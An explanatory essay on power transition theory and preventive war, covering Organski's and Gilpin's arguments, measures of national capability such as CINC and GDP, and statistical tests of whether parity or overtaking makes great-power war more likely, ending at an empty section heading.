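# Power transition theory and the danger of shifting capability gaps

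## Basic ideas: capability, dominance and change

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, is a theory in international relations that war between great powers is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state approaches or overtakes the strongest one. The idea of preventive war concerns the declining state, which may attack now because it expects to be weaker later. Scholars have used both ideas to interpret the Anglo-German rivalry before 1914 and the rise of China, and some writers on AI now ask whether a sudden national lead in that technology would be dangerous for the same reasons. These arguments share a few terms, and much of the disagreement among them is about how to measure the most basic one, capability.

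### Anarchy, hierarchy and the dominant power

"Anarchy" here means that no authority stands above states, not that there is disorder. There is no police force to stop one state from attacking another and no court to make a government keep its promises. States therefore depend on their own strength and on any allies they can find.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and the search for security, build on this starting point. Rauch (2018), in *Realism and Power Transition Theory*, cites the realist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that an anarchic order and states that wish to survive were enough to produce balance-of-power politics. A state that grows much stronger than the rest can exploit them, and nobody above it will intervene. The others foresee this, so they arm or join forces against it. When the two sides are about equal, neither can expect to gain by attacking, and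 peace holds. The standard illustrations are the coalitions that European states formed against Louis XIV and Napoleon. The theory does badly as a universal law, though it remains influential as an account of what many statesmen fear. A 2007 study by William Wohlforth and eight other scholars described eight international systems outside modern Europe in which balancing failed. In one of them, the Chinese Warring States did not combine in time to stop Qin.

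Power transition theorists begin from hierarchy rather than anarchy. *Power Transition Theory*, by Tammen, Kugler and Lemke, describes world politics as a hierarchy of nations that cooperate and compete to varying degrees. The two ideas conflict less than the words suggest, because anarchy is the lack of a legal authority above nations, which can still be ranked by their actual strength. Even without a world government, the strongest nation can still write most of the rules.

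That strongest member is the dominant power. The "order" it leads consists of the rules and institutions that states live under and the way these divide benefits among them. A challenger is a rising state able to contest the dominant power's place, whether or not it wants to. Dissatisfaction is the theory's term for a state's judgement that the existing rules and division of benefits serve it badly enough to be worth changing. Rauch insists that researchers assess dissatisfaction independently of strength. If they infer it from a state's rise, the theory becomes circular, since every rising state would count as dissatisfied by definition. Japan and West Germany after 1945 show why the distinction matters. Both became very rich, but as Lind (2024) notes, neither used its wealth to contest the military balance.

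### Counting capability

Capability means the resources a state can turn into military and political effect, such as output, population, armed forces and technology. Some scholars prefer to define power as the ability to get what one wants. That is closer to the everyday meaning of the word, but it is hard to observe before a contest. Chan points out in *So What about a Power Shift* that researchers who disagree about what power is will also have trouble measuring it. Counting resources lets researchers compare states in advance, but it leaves out skill, morale and organisation, which decide many battles.

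The best-known count is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. It comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on states and their wars. The current data set, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022 and has six components:

- total population and urban population
- iron and steel production and energy consumption
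- military personnel and military expenditure

A state's score for a given year is the average of its shares of the world total on the six components, weighted equally. A state with 30 percent of the world's steel and 6 percent of each of the other five components would score (30 + 5 × 6) ÷ 6, or 10 percent. A state would score 1 only if it had the entire world total of all six components. According to the documentation for *cow_nmc* in the statistical software package peacesciencer, the United States had the highest score on record in 1945.

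The CINC index is popular because it is transparent and covers two centuries, but it is vulnerable to data errors. One mistyped entry for Russian military personnel in 2000 (15,200 instead of 1,004) gave Russia a score of 0.11 until the project corrected it to 0.05. A more serious problem is the choice of components. Steel, soldiers and headcount are poor measures of technology or workforce quality, and the results have become hard to believe since the 1970s. Lind points out that the Soviet Union overtook the United States on CINC in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind technologically, and that India ranked third in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain.

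Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces in a year, is the main alternative. Organski favoured a measure of national output because he thought a government that feels threatened can redirect money into arms. Comparing two countries' GDP requires converting both to a common currency, using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity (PPP). Market rates show what a country's output would fetch abroad, while PPP corrects for the fact that many goods and services cost less in poorer countries. (This "parity" is unrelated to parity between rivals.) The correction also matters for military spending. Lind observes that China pays its soldiers in local currency, so converting at market rates understates what its military budget buys.

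GDP can overstate the power of a country with a very large and very poor population, which may produce a great deal in total but consume nearly all of it, leaving little for a navy. The political scientist Michael Beckley distinguishes gross resources from net resources, which are what is left after a country has fed, governed and protected its own people. He approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. This doesn't actually subtract those expenses, but it ranks a populous, poor country below a less populous, richer one with the same GDP. Since GDP per head is GDP divided by population, the product equals GDP squared divided by population. A challenger with four times the dominant power's population therefore needs twice the dominant power's GDP to match it.

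### One pair of states, several dates

The capability gap is the difference between two states' capabilities at one time. Parity is rough equality. Rauch gives the usual convention, under which a state is at parity with the leader if it has between 80% and 120% of the leader's capability. Overtaking is the moment when the rising state's capability passes that of the dominant state. Preponderance, the opposite of parity, is one state's clear superiority over every possible challenger.

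For the United States and China, estimates of capability, dominance and change depend heavily on the measure used. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compares several measures for the years since 1980. Lind calculated China's standing in 2023, and an essay from the policy centre CIRSD gives projected GDP for 2025 at market exchange rates, roughly $30 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China.

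| Measure | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC | Overtakes in 1995 (Fisunoglu and colleagues) |
| GDP at PPP | Overtakes about 2015 (Fisunoglu and colleagues); 130 percent of the US level in 2023 (Lind) |
| GDP weighted by political capacity | Approaches parity about 2019 (Fisunoglu and colleagues) |
| GDP at market exchange rates | No overtaking; about 67 percent in 2025, from the CIRSD figures |
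| GDP × GDP per head | No overtaking; 36 percent in 2023 (Lind) |

Political capacity, in the third row, scores how close a government comes to raising the tax revenue it feasibly could, adjusted for life expectancy. Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer this weighted measure for current comparisons and plain GDP for long-run ones. The last row follows from the arithmetic above. China has a little over four times the American population, so it would need slightly more than double the American GDP to match the United States on Beckley's measure. At 130 percent of American GDP, it is well short of that.

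Researchers who use CINC will conclude that China passed the United States three decades ago without a war, while those who use Beckley's measure will conclude that China has not passed the United States and may never do so. The same two countries can therefore count as a peaceful transition in one data set and not as a transition in another.

To find out which measures of capability are better, Lind checked which ones reproduce the list of states that historians and political scientists regard as the great powers of 1820 to 1990. GDP and Beckley's measure both separate the great powers from other countries, but GDP per head alone does not, because many small countries are rich. Fisunoglu and colleagues reject CINC because it shows China overtaking the United States in 1995, which few people would accept. Both arguments judge a measure by whether its results match what experts already believed.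 That is enough to discard CINC for recent decades, but it can't settle cases on which the experts disagree, such as China.

Lind concludes, more radically, that overtaking is the wrong thing to look for. In her data the typical great power had only 27 percent of the leading state's GDP, and the middle half had between 17 and 45 percent. The Soviet Union peaked at about 44 percent of American GDP and still sustained a worldwide rivalry for decades. A state can evidently become a dangerous competitor long before parity. However, her figures concern the ability to compete and do not show whether war becomes more likely as the gap closes.

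States also differ in their willingness to convert wealth into arms. In 1980 Japan was at 32 percent of the American level on Beckley's measure, about twice the median for a great power, but its military spending was 6 percent of the American figure. All the economic measures count what a state could mobilise, which may differ greatly from what it has mobilised.

### The size of a gap and the speed at which it changes

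A capability gap is the difference between two states' capabilities at one moment. A power shift is a change in that gap over time, and it has both a size and a speed. Writers often confuse the two, for example by calling a world "unstable" because it is unequal. Three imaginary pairs of states show the difference. In each pair, the stronger state's capability stays at 100, and neither state has allies.

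| Pair | Weaker state now | Weaker state in ten years | Gap now | Gap in ten years | Change in gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal and static | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unequal and static | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Unequal and closing fast | 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 | −4 |

Balance-of-power theorists are not worried by two states with equal capabilities, since neither can expect an easy victory. They fear an unequal pair whose capability gap is not changing, because nothing restrains the stronger state from aggression. Power transition theorists, by contrast, think an unequal pair is safer, because the stronger state gets what it wants without fighting and the weaker one would be foolish to fight. They consider equality dangerous because each side can hope to win, and the danger becomes acute if one of them is dissatisfied.

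The closing pair is harder to place because its gap today is exactly the same as that of the static unequal pair, so the two can be distinguished only by looking at change over time. According to Rauch, a basic difference between the schools is that realists mostly look at the distribution of power at one point in time, while power transition theorists follow its development. For power transition theorists, the closing pair is the classic warning case, safe enough now but at the edge of parity in ten years. Balance-of-power theorists see the pair moving towards the equality they recommend, but they also hold that any marked rise disturbs the existing arrangement and may provoke a fight on the way. A third group of scholars, who study war as a failure of bargaining, thinks the danger lies in the speed of the shift, whatever the level at which it starts or ends.

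A capability gap can also narrow because the stronger state loses ground. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found in its 2026 Asia Power Index that the United States and China were closer than at any time since the index began in 2018 (*China*, 2026). China's score had fallen by 0.1, and the analysts attribute the narrower gap to American missteps.

Once states have allies, balance and parity can differ, because parity compares single states while balance compares whole alliances. Suppose state A has 100 units and its ally B has 20, and three states with 40 units each oppose them. The alliances are balanced at 120 units each, yet no state comes near parity with A. If all five states had 100 units instead, every state would be at parity with every other, but the alliances would be unbalanced at 200 against 300. Rauch finds that power transition and balance-of-power theorists both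 expect peace in the first case and conflict in the second. They disagree when balance and parity occur together, or when both are absent. Rauch judged that the United States with its many allies, facing a China that had few, was close to having neither, which power transition theorists find reassuring and balance-of-power theorists do not.

### Preventive and preemptive war

A state may strike first for two different reasons. In a preemptive war, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and wants to strike before it does. Israel's air attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967 is the usual example. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel's leaders acted on the belief that war was imminent. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked, but the classification depends on what the attacker believed.

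In a preventive war, the attacker expects to be weaker later and prefers to fight now, even if the other side isn't planning an attack. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description better than that of a preemptive war, because the Bush administration argued that Iraq's weapons programmes would make it more dangerous with time and that it would be a mistake to wait until the threat was imminent. The administration nevertheless called its doctrine "preemption", and the word has been used inconsistently ever since. Some recent writing on AI uses "preemptive" both for a strike on forces about to launch and for a strike on a research programme that could give a rival an advantage years from now.

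A state that fears an imminent attack may relax if its rival pulls back its troops, but a pullback does much less to reassure a state that fears what its rival will be able to do in ten years.

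## Organski's theory of power transitions

In *World Politics* (1958), Organski argued that a preponderance of power keeps the peace, while most scholars at the time credited the balance of power. He and the political scientist Jacek Kugler tested and revised this argument in *The War Ledger* (1980) and returned to it in a retrospective essay in 1989.

### Growth from within

Organski thought states gained strength mainly through industrialisation, whereas balance-of-power theorists mostly emphasised alliances and conquest. In *Power Transition*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, he divides the process into three stages, though he admits that it is continuous.

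Organski calls the first stage potential power. The country lives mainly by subsistence farming, its government is inefficient, and ordinary people have little to do with the state beyond paying taxes. Its population may be enormous, but the government can make little use of it. Organski's example was India, which other governments already treated with some deference because of what it might become. In the second stage, transitional growth, output rises, the death rate falls, the population grows, and a larger and more efficient bureaucracy tightens its control over the country. Nationalism is often strong. In the third stage, power maturity, the country is fully industrial and still growing, but more slowly, so its power declines relative to that of countries in transitional growth. Organski placed the United States and western Europe in this stage, and the Soviet Union of his day at the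 end of transitional growth.

Organski says that if all countries had industrialised together at the same speed, their ranking need not have changed much. Instead, Britain industrialised first and the others followed at intervals, each with its own burst of growth. The effect of a country's growth on other states depends on its size as well as its speed, which is why Organski expected China's growth to matter so much. Kim and Gates (2015) point out in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China* that he foresaw China's rise in 1958 but was far more cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States.

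Organski limited his theory to the period from about 1750, before which no country was industrial, to perhaps 2050, by which time he guessed every country would be. He thought balance-of-power theory might better explain the age of dynasties, when kings of roughly equal strength changed sides freely. He added that automation could give mature states another rapid gain in power and prolong their lead, though he expected it to destroy the nation-state eventually.

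### The argument and its weak points

Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with the dominant nation at the top, then a few great powers, the middle powers, the small powers and, in 1958, the colonies. *Power Transitions* (Tammen, Kugler and colleagues, 2000) describes the great powers as potential rivals of the dominant state who also help it maintain the system. Dissatisfied states are common near the bottom, where they are too weak to do much about it. The dangerous ones are the few that are both powerful and dissatisfied. According to a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition Theory*, these are usually countries that reached full power after others had established the order and allocated its benefits.

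With the steps made explicit, the argument runs as follows:

1. Since about 1750, most large changes in the relative power of states have come from industrialisation.
2. Countries industrialise at different times, and a populous latecomer can eventually catch up with the leader.
3. The strongest state leads an order whose rules and division of benefits it and its allies settled before the latecomer had grown.
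4. Some latecomers judge that this order serves them badly, and the leading states do not concede enough to change their minds.
5. A state with little chance of winning will not start a major war, however dissatisfied it is.
6. The dominant state gains from the existing order and so has no reason to start one.
7. Near parity, a dissatisfied challenger has a real chance of winning, and the dominant state will fight to keep its place.

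Major war is therefore most likely when a challenger is both dissatisfied and near parity. Tammen and colleagues call the theory a probabilistic tool.

If there is parity but no dissatisfaction, nobody has a reason to fight over the order, and the leadership can change hands peacefully. Organski's example is the United States, which took over from Britain within the same international order. If there is dissatisfaction but no parity, premise 5 implies that there should be no war. The Soviet Union led a competing order, but its GDP stayed far short of parity, and it never fought the United States directly, though nuclear weapons are an obvious alternative explanation. The prediction of no war also requires premise 6, because the challenger's weakness would not stop the dominant state from attacking.

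Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, dispute the first three of these premises. They find that no state has been able to order the system to suit itself for long at the expense of the other major powers, and that transitions are rare and seldom come from uneven economic growth. In their account, transitions more often result from wars than cause them. The Second World War, for example, wrecked Germany and Japan and left the United States and the Soviet Union as the two leading powers. But with so few transitions to study, reclassifying two or three can change the result for either side, and the choice of capability measure is enough to do that.

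Organski's preferred evidence for peace through preponderance is the century from 1815 to 1914, when Britain was the leading power. But in that period Britain fought Russia in the Crimea, and Prussia defeated Austria and then France with little regard for British wishes. None of these wars decided who would lead the world, as a defender of the theory can point out, but this defence reduces the claim from peace among great powers to the absence of the largest wars.

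Premise 4 has a gap. A latecomer that grows steadily could demand a little more each year, and a leader that sees the growth coming could grant it. The latecomer would then have no great grievance by the time it reached parity, and parity would matter no more than reaching 70 percent of the leader's power. Organski observes that peaceful bids for redistribution have proved inadequate, but he gives no general reason why the two sides should fail to agree. Later bargaining theorists tried to supply one.

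Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is difficult to reconcile with premise 5. Japan was deeply dissatisfied, but its economy was less than a quarter the size of America's. Its leaders knew they would lose a long war, so they gambled on a short one.

### Who attacks, and when

In his early work, Organski held that challengers start these wars, and do so as they approach equal power but before they reach it. This is puzzling, because if the challenger is growing faster, it would be stronger if it waited.

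A simple calculation shows when a challenger should wait rather than attack. Suppose that it values a new order at 100, that war would do it 20 worth of damage whether it won or lost, and that its chance of victory this year is 45 percent. Fighting now is worth 45 − 20, or 25. Waiting means another year under rules it dislikes, so suppose also that a year's delay reduces the value of fighting by 5 percent. If the chance of victory rises to 50 percent by next year, waiting is worth 0.95 × (50 − 20), or 28.5, and the challenger should wait. If the chance rises only to 46 percent, waiting is worth 0.95 × (46 − 20), or 24.7, and it should attack now. At these values, the challenger should wait if its chance of victory will rise by more than about 1.3 percentage points over the year.

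An early attack therefore makes sense for a challenger whose rise is slowing, as Organski's third stage leads one to expect. Others have developed this idea. According to Joshua Goldstein's summary in P2P Foundation's *Power Transition School of Hegemonic Studies*, Charles Doran and Wes Parsons fitted curves of rise and decline to nine great powers and linked the risk of war to a state's place on its curve. Michael Beckley argued in 2023 that rising powers have lashed out when they realised they would not catch their rivals.

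By this calculation, a challenger that is still rising fast has no such reason, yet Organski thought that fast rises upset other states more than slow ones. He needs another explanation for an early attack in that case. The challenger's leaders may be impatient or overconfident, or they may fear that the dominant state will strike first. The last explanation is plausible, but it gives the dominant state a motive for war, which contradicts premise 6.

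By 1980 Organski had changed his mind about the timing. He and Kugler reported in *The War Ledger* that the major wars they studied had come after the challenger overtook the dominant state. Germany's economy, for instance, had passed Britain's on most estimates by 1914. This removes the puzzle about waiting but raises the question of why a state that is already ahead would fight, when it might expect to get its way without war. *The War Ledger* was also less definite about motive. In the passage that P2P Foundation quotes, a nation's gains may frighten others into trying to reverse them by war, or the gaining nation may fight to make its advantage permanent.

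Organski and Kugler still said that the weaker side is more likely to be the aggressor. This is hard to reconcile with a war that begins after the overtaking, because by then the old leader is the weaker state. The two claims are consistent if the challenger has overtaken the dominant state itself but is still weaker than that state and its allies combined. But then measurements of capability have to include allies from the start.

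DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, assess such revisions by the standard of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who called a change to a theory progressive if it led to new predictions that held up, and degenerating if it only protected the theory from contrary evidence. They judge the treatment of timing and initiation to be degenerating. This seems fair, because a theory that allows either side to start a war shortly before or after the overtaking rules out much less than Organski's 1958 version did.

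### Recognising dissatisfaction in advance

Dissatisfaction is as important as parity in the theory, and it is much harder to observe. The theory is useful only if analysts can identify dissatisfaction before a war, because anyone can call a state dissatisfied after it has gone to war.

Governments have reasons to hide their dissatisfaction with the international order. Duan argues in *Power transition in process* (2025) that dominant powers have trouble identifying a challenger early, partly because a rising state may, while it is weak, deliberately accommodate the stronger one to avoid provoking it. So a rising state that means to challenge the order later may behave for decades like one that is content with it.

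Researchers have mostly relied on two proxies for a rising state's satisfaction, one of which is alliance similarity. They list each state's commitments to every other state, from a defence pact down to nothing, and compare the rising state's list with the dominant power's. They treat similar lists as a sign that the rising state is satisfied. A common score, S, runs from 1 for identical lists to −1 for the most different lists possible. In its simplest form, S is 1 − 2D, where D is the total difference between the lists divided by the largest possible total.

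Two hostile states in a world with twenty others could each have a defence pact (scored 3) with one country, a different one in each case, and no commitment (scored 0) to the rest. Their scores would differ by 3 for two countries, a total of 6 out of a possible 60, so S would be 1 − 2 × 6/60, or 0.8. The two enemies would look like friends because neither is allied with any of the other eighteen countries. Britain had few formal allies in the late nineteenth century, so any isolated state would have resembled it. Alliances also mostly concern security, and a government can be content with its allies but still resent the rules of trade or its lack of a say in writing them.

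The other proxy is an extraordinary arms build-up, in which the rising state's military spending grows unusually fast and outpaces the dominant state's. Suzanne Werner worked on this measure in the 1990s with both Kugler and Douglas Lemke. Because arming is expensive, a government is less likely to do it for show. The measure also classifies post-war Japan correctly, since Japan could have armed heavily and did not. But a satisfied state will also arm if it expects to be attacked, and military spending is itself a component of capability in CINC, so the measure of dissatisfaction can overlap with the measure of parity. An arms build-up also often comes late, so one that appears five years before a war may reflect preparations for that war rather than the grievance behind it.

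Neither proxy measures whether a government thinks the order serves it badly. Both can show that a state is moving away from the dominant power, which may be enough for statistical work on many cases. They are weak evidence of dissatisfaction in a single rising state, and a low reading is little reassurance if Duan is right about accommodation.

### Regions and allies

Organski wrote about the top of one worldwide pyramid, which gives very few cases. Lemke adds many more by arguing that the large pyramid contains smaller ones, each with a local dominant power and a local status quo over matters such as borders or access to a river. Bolivia and Paraguay, which fought over the Chaco region in the 1930s, could reach each other with an army but could not have threatened Britain or the United States, so the local hierarchy was the one that mattered to them. Lemke groups states by estimating how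 much of its strength each could still use against the others after crossing the distance and terrain between them.

Lemke's extension applies Organski's argument within each region, measuring parity and dissatisfaction against the local leader. It also requires that the great powers leave the region alone, because if one of them intervenes, the local balance no longer determines the outcome. DiCicco and Levy count this extension as progressive because it makes predictions about countries that the original theory ignored. *Generalizing power transitions as a cause of war* (Fogg, 2009) proposes a continuous version of Lemke's idea that does not require first identifying great powers or regional hierarchies.

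In articles from 1989 onwards, Woosang Kim extended the theory by changing what counts as a state's strength. Organski's article mentions a challenger "and its allies" approaching equality, but he regarded alliances as more or less fixed, because economic and military ties made it too costly for a modern state to leave its international order. China's break with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and its cooperation with the United States a decade later, suggest that he overstated this.

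Kim therefore adds to each side the help it can expect from others. If the dominant state has 100 units and no reliable ally, a challenger with 60 is well short of parity. If the challenger has an ally with 40 units and an even chance of joining the war, its expected strength is 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 80, which is parity by the usual convention. Because alliances can produce parity without economic growth, Kim could apply the theory to wars before 1750, which Organski had excluded. However, power shifts are then no longer slow or easy to foresee, since one alliance can quickly bring a challenger to parity and another can undo it. Kim's version is also closer to balance-of-power theory because both now compare coalitions, although they still disagree about whether equality between coalitions is dangerous.

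### Gilpin and the declining state

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) starts from a similar picture, in which a leading state sets the rules and uneven growth undermines its position. Gilpin reasons more like an economist. States try to change the system when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and they keep expanding until further expansion brings no net benefit. The system is then in equilibrium, but this does not last, because the leader's costs of defending its position tend to rise faster than its means of paying for them, while its technology spreads to its rivals.

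A gap opens between power and prestige, by which Gilpin means a state's reputation for power. The old leader still has the privileges and deference that its former strength earned, while the rising state lacks these benefits despite its strength. A hegemonic war, fought over who will lead the system, resolves this mismatch and produces a new equilibrium. The theory does not depend on industrialization, so Gilpin applies it to both ancient Greece and modern Europe.

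Gilpin differs from Organski mainly on premise 6. In Gilpin's account, a declining leader can try to raise more resources, or it can cut its commitments, as Britain did before 1914 when it gave way to the United States in the western hemisphere and allied with Japan. But he thinks the most attractive response is often to remove the source of the problem through a preventive war, while the leader still has the military advantage.

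If he is right, the most dangerous period may come well before parity, when the challenger has 50 or 60 percent of the leader's capability and is rising quickly. Organski would call that period safe because he thought the leader's preponderance keeps the peace, but that preponderance would then make it feasible for the leader to attack.

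## Statistical tests of parity and overtaking

Organski first expected war just before parity and later just after the overtaking, while Gilpin thought a declining leader might attack well before either. Counting wars should help decide between these views if researchers also count the periods when states in the same position stayed at peace. But very few states have ever been able to overtake a leader, so researchers have had to work with a handful of cases or widen the theory to include many more states.

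### The test in *The War Ledger*

*The War Ledger* compares the balance of power and power transition theory with a third model, collective security. Collective security, the idea behind the League of Nations, predicts peace if all other states stand ready to combine against an aggressor. Like power transition theory, it holds that lopsided power keeps the peace, so the test mainly compares these two models with the balance of power.

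Organski and Kugler divided 1860 to 1975 into periods of roughly twenty years and measured capability by gross national product. They concentrated on "contenders", meaning the strongest great power and any other with at least 80 percent of its capability, or the three strongest if no other came that close. Each case was one pair of contenders in one period. A war counted only if great powers fought on both sides, losses were exceptionally heavy and the loser gave up territory or population. The Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars qualified.

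| Relation between the two contenders | No major war | Major war | Share with war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal, no overtaking | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Equal, with overtaking | 5 | 5 | 50% |

All five cases of war are in the bottom row. If they had been distributed at random among the twenty cases, the chance that all five would fall among the ten overtakings would be only about 1.6 percent. But this calculation wrongly treats the cases as independent. Only four wars met the definition, so at least one of them must appear more than once. The result is also fragile. If a revised GNP estimate moved one case of war from the bottom row to the middle one, the chance of a pattern at least that lopsided would rise to about 10 percent.

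The table is much better evidence about overtaking than about parity. Six equal pairs went through a whole period without an overtaking, and none of them fought. Only four pairs were unequal, and a random distribution of the wars would leave all four at peace 28 percent of the time. That is a weak basis for rejecting the balance-of-power view that inequality is dangerous. Half of the overtakings were peaceful, so an overtaking is clearly not sufficient for a major war between contenders, and the table suggests at most that it is necessary.

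The choice of contenders also affects the result. Organski and Kugler left out powers outside the central network of great-power alliances, which excluded the United States for most of the period even though it had the largest economy. Including its overtaking of Britain, the best-known peaceful transition, would have added another case without war to the bottom row.

### Parity in larger samples

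Later researchers mostly stopped limiting their studies to a short list of contenders and studied dyads, or pairs of states. Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined pairs year by year from 1816 to 1965 and found war more likely when neither state had an overwhelming advantage. This finding concerns only parity, because it compares pairs by the size of the capability gap, regardless of whether either state was rising.

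Lemke and Werner, in *Power parity, commitment to change, and war* (1996), added a measure of dissatisfaction. They treat parity as the opportunity to fight and an extraordinary military build-up as a sign of willingness, and they count a challenger as committed to change when its build-up exceeds the dominant state's. Their sample consists of the great-power contenders and some minor powers in South America, grouped into local hierarchies. War was more likely when parity and the larger build-up occurred together. The difference was statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but significance does not show how large the increase in risk was.

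In *Regions of War and Peace*, Lemke (2002) applied the same two conditions, parity and dissatisfaction, to Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America. He estimated how far each army could reach using sources such as missionaries' travel records. Both conditions were associated with war across these regions, but the increase in risk varied. Lemke thinks this is most likely because the regions had progressed unevenly towards development. The theory therefore applies to minor powers, but the strength of the effect depends on a further condition that Organski did not include.

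Grouping states into regional hierarchies also causes problems. Fogg objects that Lemke's method separates China and India because of the Himalayas, and so excludes their 1962 war. Fogg's continuous version avoids this by scoring every pair of states on power and distance.

These results partly conflict with those of Organski and Kugler. In the larger samples, two states that stay roughly equal for decades are at higher risk than an unequal pair, while in *The War Ledger* equal pairs without an overtaking never fought. Six cases are too few to outweigh the later evidence. Still, evidence that parity is dangerous does not show that overtaking is, and writers who cite "power transition" studies often fail to distinguish the two. Parity might be dangerous for a reason unrelated to growth. William Reed, for example, suggests that evenly matched rivals find it hardest to judge each other's strength.

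### Speed and expected shifts

In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow treat an overtaking as one kind of power shift. If both sides can foresee the shift, they argue, the declining state should make concessions as the other state rises, and it should not matter whether the rising state reaches 70, 100 or 130 percent of the declining state's capability. In their model equality has no special effect, and the rising state is more willing to fight if it is more inclined to take risks, is less satisfied with the status quo, or expects smaller losses from war.

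Statistical work on great powers has led some researchers to insist on counting allies when measuring a state's power. Declining states tend to look for allies, so the real transition may come some time after the rising state's own resources exceed its rival's. This could explain why Organski and Kugler found that wars followed the overtaking. The challenger was already ahead in gross national product, but the two coalitions may only just have become equal.

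The evidence that the speed of a power shift matters is thinner. Fogg's 2009 MIT thesis uses more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001 and finds that faster shifts in relative power go with a higher probability of war. However, it measures power by CINC, which includes military personnel and spending. A state that mobilises because it expects a war will therefore appear to gain power suddenly just before the war begins, so some of the apparent effect of speed may come from preparations for war.

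Fogg also checked which side started the wars, a question on which DiCicco and Levy had accused power transition theorists of retreating. According to Fogg, Lemke argues that the rising state usually provokes the war, even if it does not always declare it, but Fogg finds that the dissatisfied state is usually not responsible. The two may be measuring different things, since it is far easier to record who attacked than who provoked the attack. But "provoked" is vague enough to reconcile the theory with almost any list of attackers, which was DiCicco and Levy's complaint. Defenders of the theory have a stronger case when they cite Lemke's regional work, which DiCicco and Levy themselves counted as progress.

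Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) addresses a basic flaw in all tests based on observed shifts in power. A successful preventive war stops the rival's rise, so the data show a war and no large shift. Bell and Johnson instead estimated the shift that states had reason to expect, and found that preventive war was more likely when the expected shift was larger. This matches the theory of preventive war more closely, but the evidence is still indirect because a statistical forecast of a rival's growth may differ greatly from what its enemies believed at the time.

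### Rare wars and missing transitions

Most of the half a million observations record two states not fighting in an ordinary year, just as they had not fought the year before. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of wars, and there have been only about a hundred between states since 1816. A world war also produces many warring pairs at once, but these are not independent observations because the decisions that led to the fighting were closely connected.

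Because wars are rare, the effects of parity are hard to interpret as well as to estimate. Suppose that a pair of states has a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year when one is much stronger, and a 3 in 1,000 chance at parity. Tripling the risk would be an important result, but a pair that stayed at parity for twenty years would still have about a 94 percent chance of avoiding war.

Researchers can get more cases by counting lesser conflicts or by going further back in history. The online textbook chapter *Commitment Problems* takes the first approach. It sets up a test of whether future power shifts make militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force, more likely. Graham Allison takes the second approach with the sixteen cases behind his "Thucydides trap". Both approaches add events that may have different causes from a modern great-power war. A state may make threats, for instance,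 because it hopes to avoid fighting.

A further problem is that states try to avoid the transitions they expect to be violent. Suppose there are twenty possible overtakings, ten of them dangerous, with a 60 percent chance of war, and ten fairly safe, with a 10 percent chance. If all twenty took place, there would be about seven wars, a rate of 35 percent. But if in eight of the dangerous cases the challenger held back or the leader prevented the overtaking without fighting, only twelve overtakings would take place, and about two would end in war, a rate of 18 percent. A researcher who looked only at completed overtakings would underestimate the danger of overtaking by about half.

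Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), observes that established great powers mostly admitted successful newcomers to their ranks. They did so with Prussia and Russia in the 1700s, with Germany after its unification, with the United States by about 1900, and with Japan after it defeated Russia. Lebow regards this as the opposite of what power transition theory predicts. A defender of the theory could reply that the great powers made room for these states because they saw the danger of refusing. Both readings fit the historical record, so counting wars cannot show which is right.

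### When the measure decides the result

Lebow and Valentino's critique of the theory in *Lost in transition* depends heavily on how they rank states. Lebow explains that they multiplied each country's GDP by its population. On this measure, Russia overtook Spain in the early 1700s and led until 1895, when the United States passed it. China overtook the United States in the 1980s. Germany never led, so its two world wars cannot have resulted from it overtaking the leading state.

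Michael Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head, so for a given GDP, a larger population lowers a country's score instead of raising it. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country is four times as strong as the other by Lebow and Valentino's measure and a quarter as strong by Beckley's.

Most people in the nineteenth century would have been surprised to learn that Russia was ahead of Britain. Lebow says that contemporaries saw France as the leading power until 1815 and Britain afterwards, joined later by Germany. He attributes the discrepancy to governments' choices, since a state could look stronger than its resources warranted by spending heavily on its army, as Prussia did in 1786 with about three-quarters of its income. He concludes that perceptions of power matter more than power itself. If he is right, a list of transitions in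 GDP times population is a poor test of whether transitions cause war, because the leaders involved did not know they were happening.

Power transition scholars reply with results from more conventional measures. Tammen and colleagues use GDP and find transitions behind the Franco-Prussian War and both world wars. Fogg cites a 1997 study by Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park as evidence that the theory works with both GDP and CINC. These results offer some support, but they would be more convincing if the theory's supporters had chosen a measure before looking at which wars it explained.

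In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel found that the usual ratio of two states' CINC scores predicts who prevails in a militarised dispute barely better than guessing. They used machine learning to build a better predictor from the same underlying data. When they used it to replicate an earlier study of power and the division of benefits, the conclusion changed: conflict was most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. Of the replications, this one raises the most serious doubts about using a CINC ratio to establish the effect of parity. Since 2020, researchers have done more to improve measures of capability than to repeat the older war studies with them, so it is unclear how many of those studies' findings would hold.

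### Who starts wars, and for what

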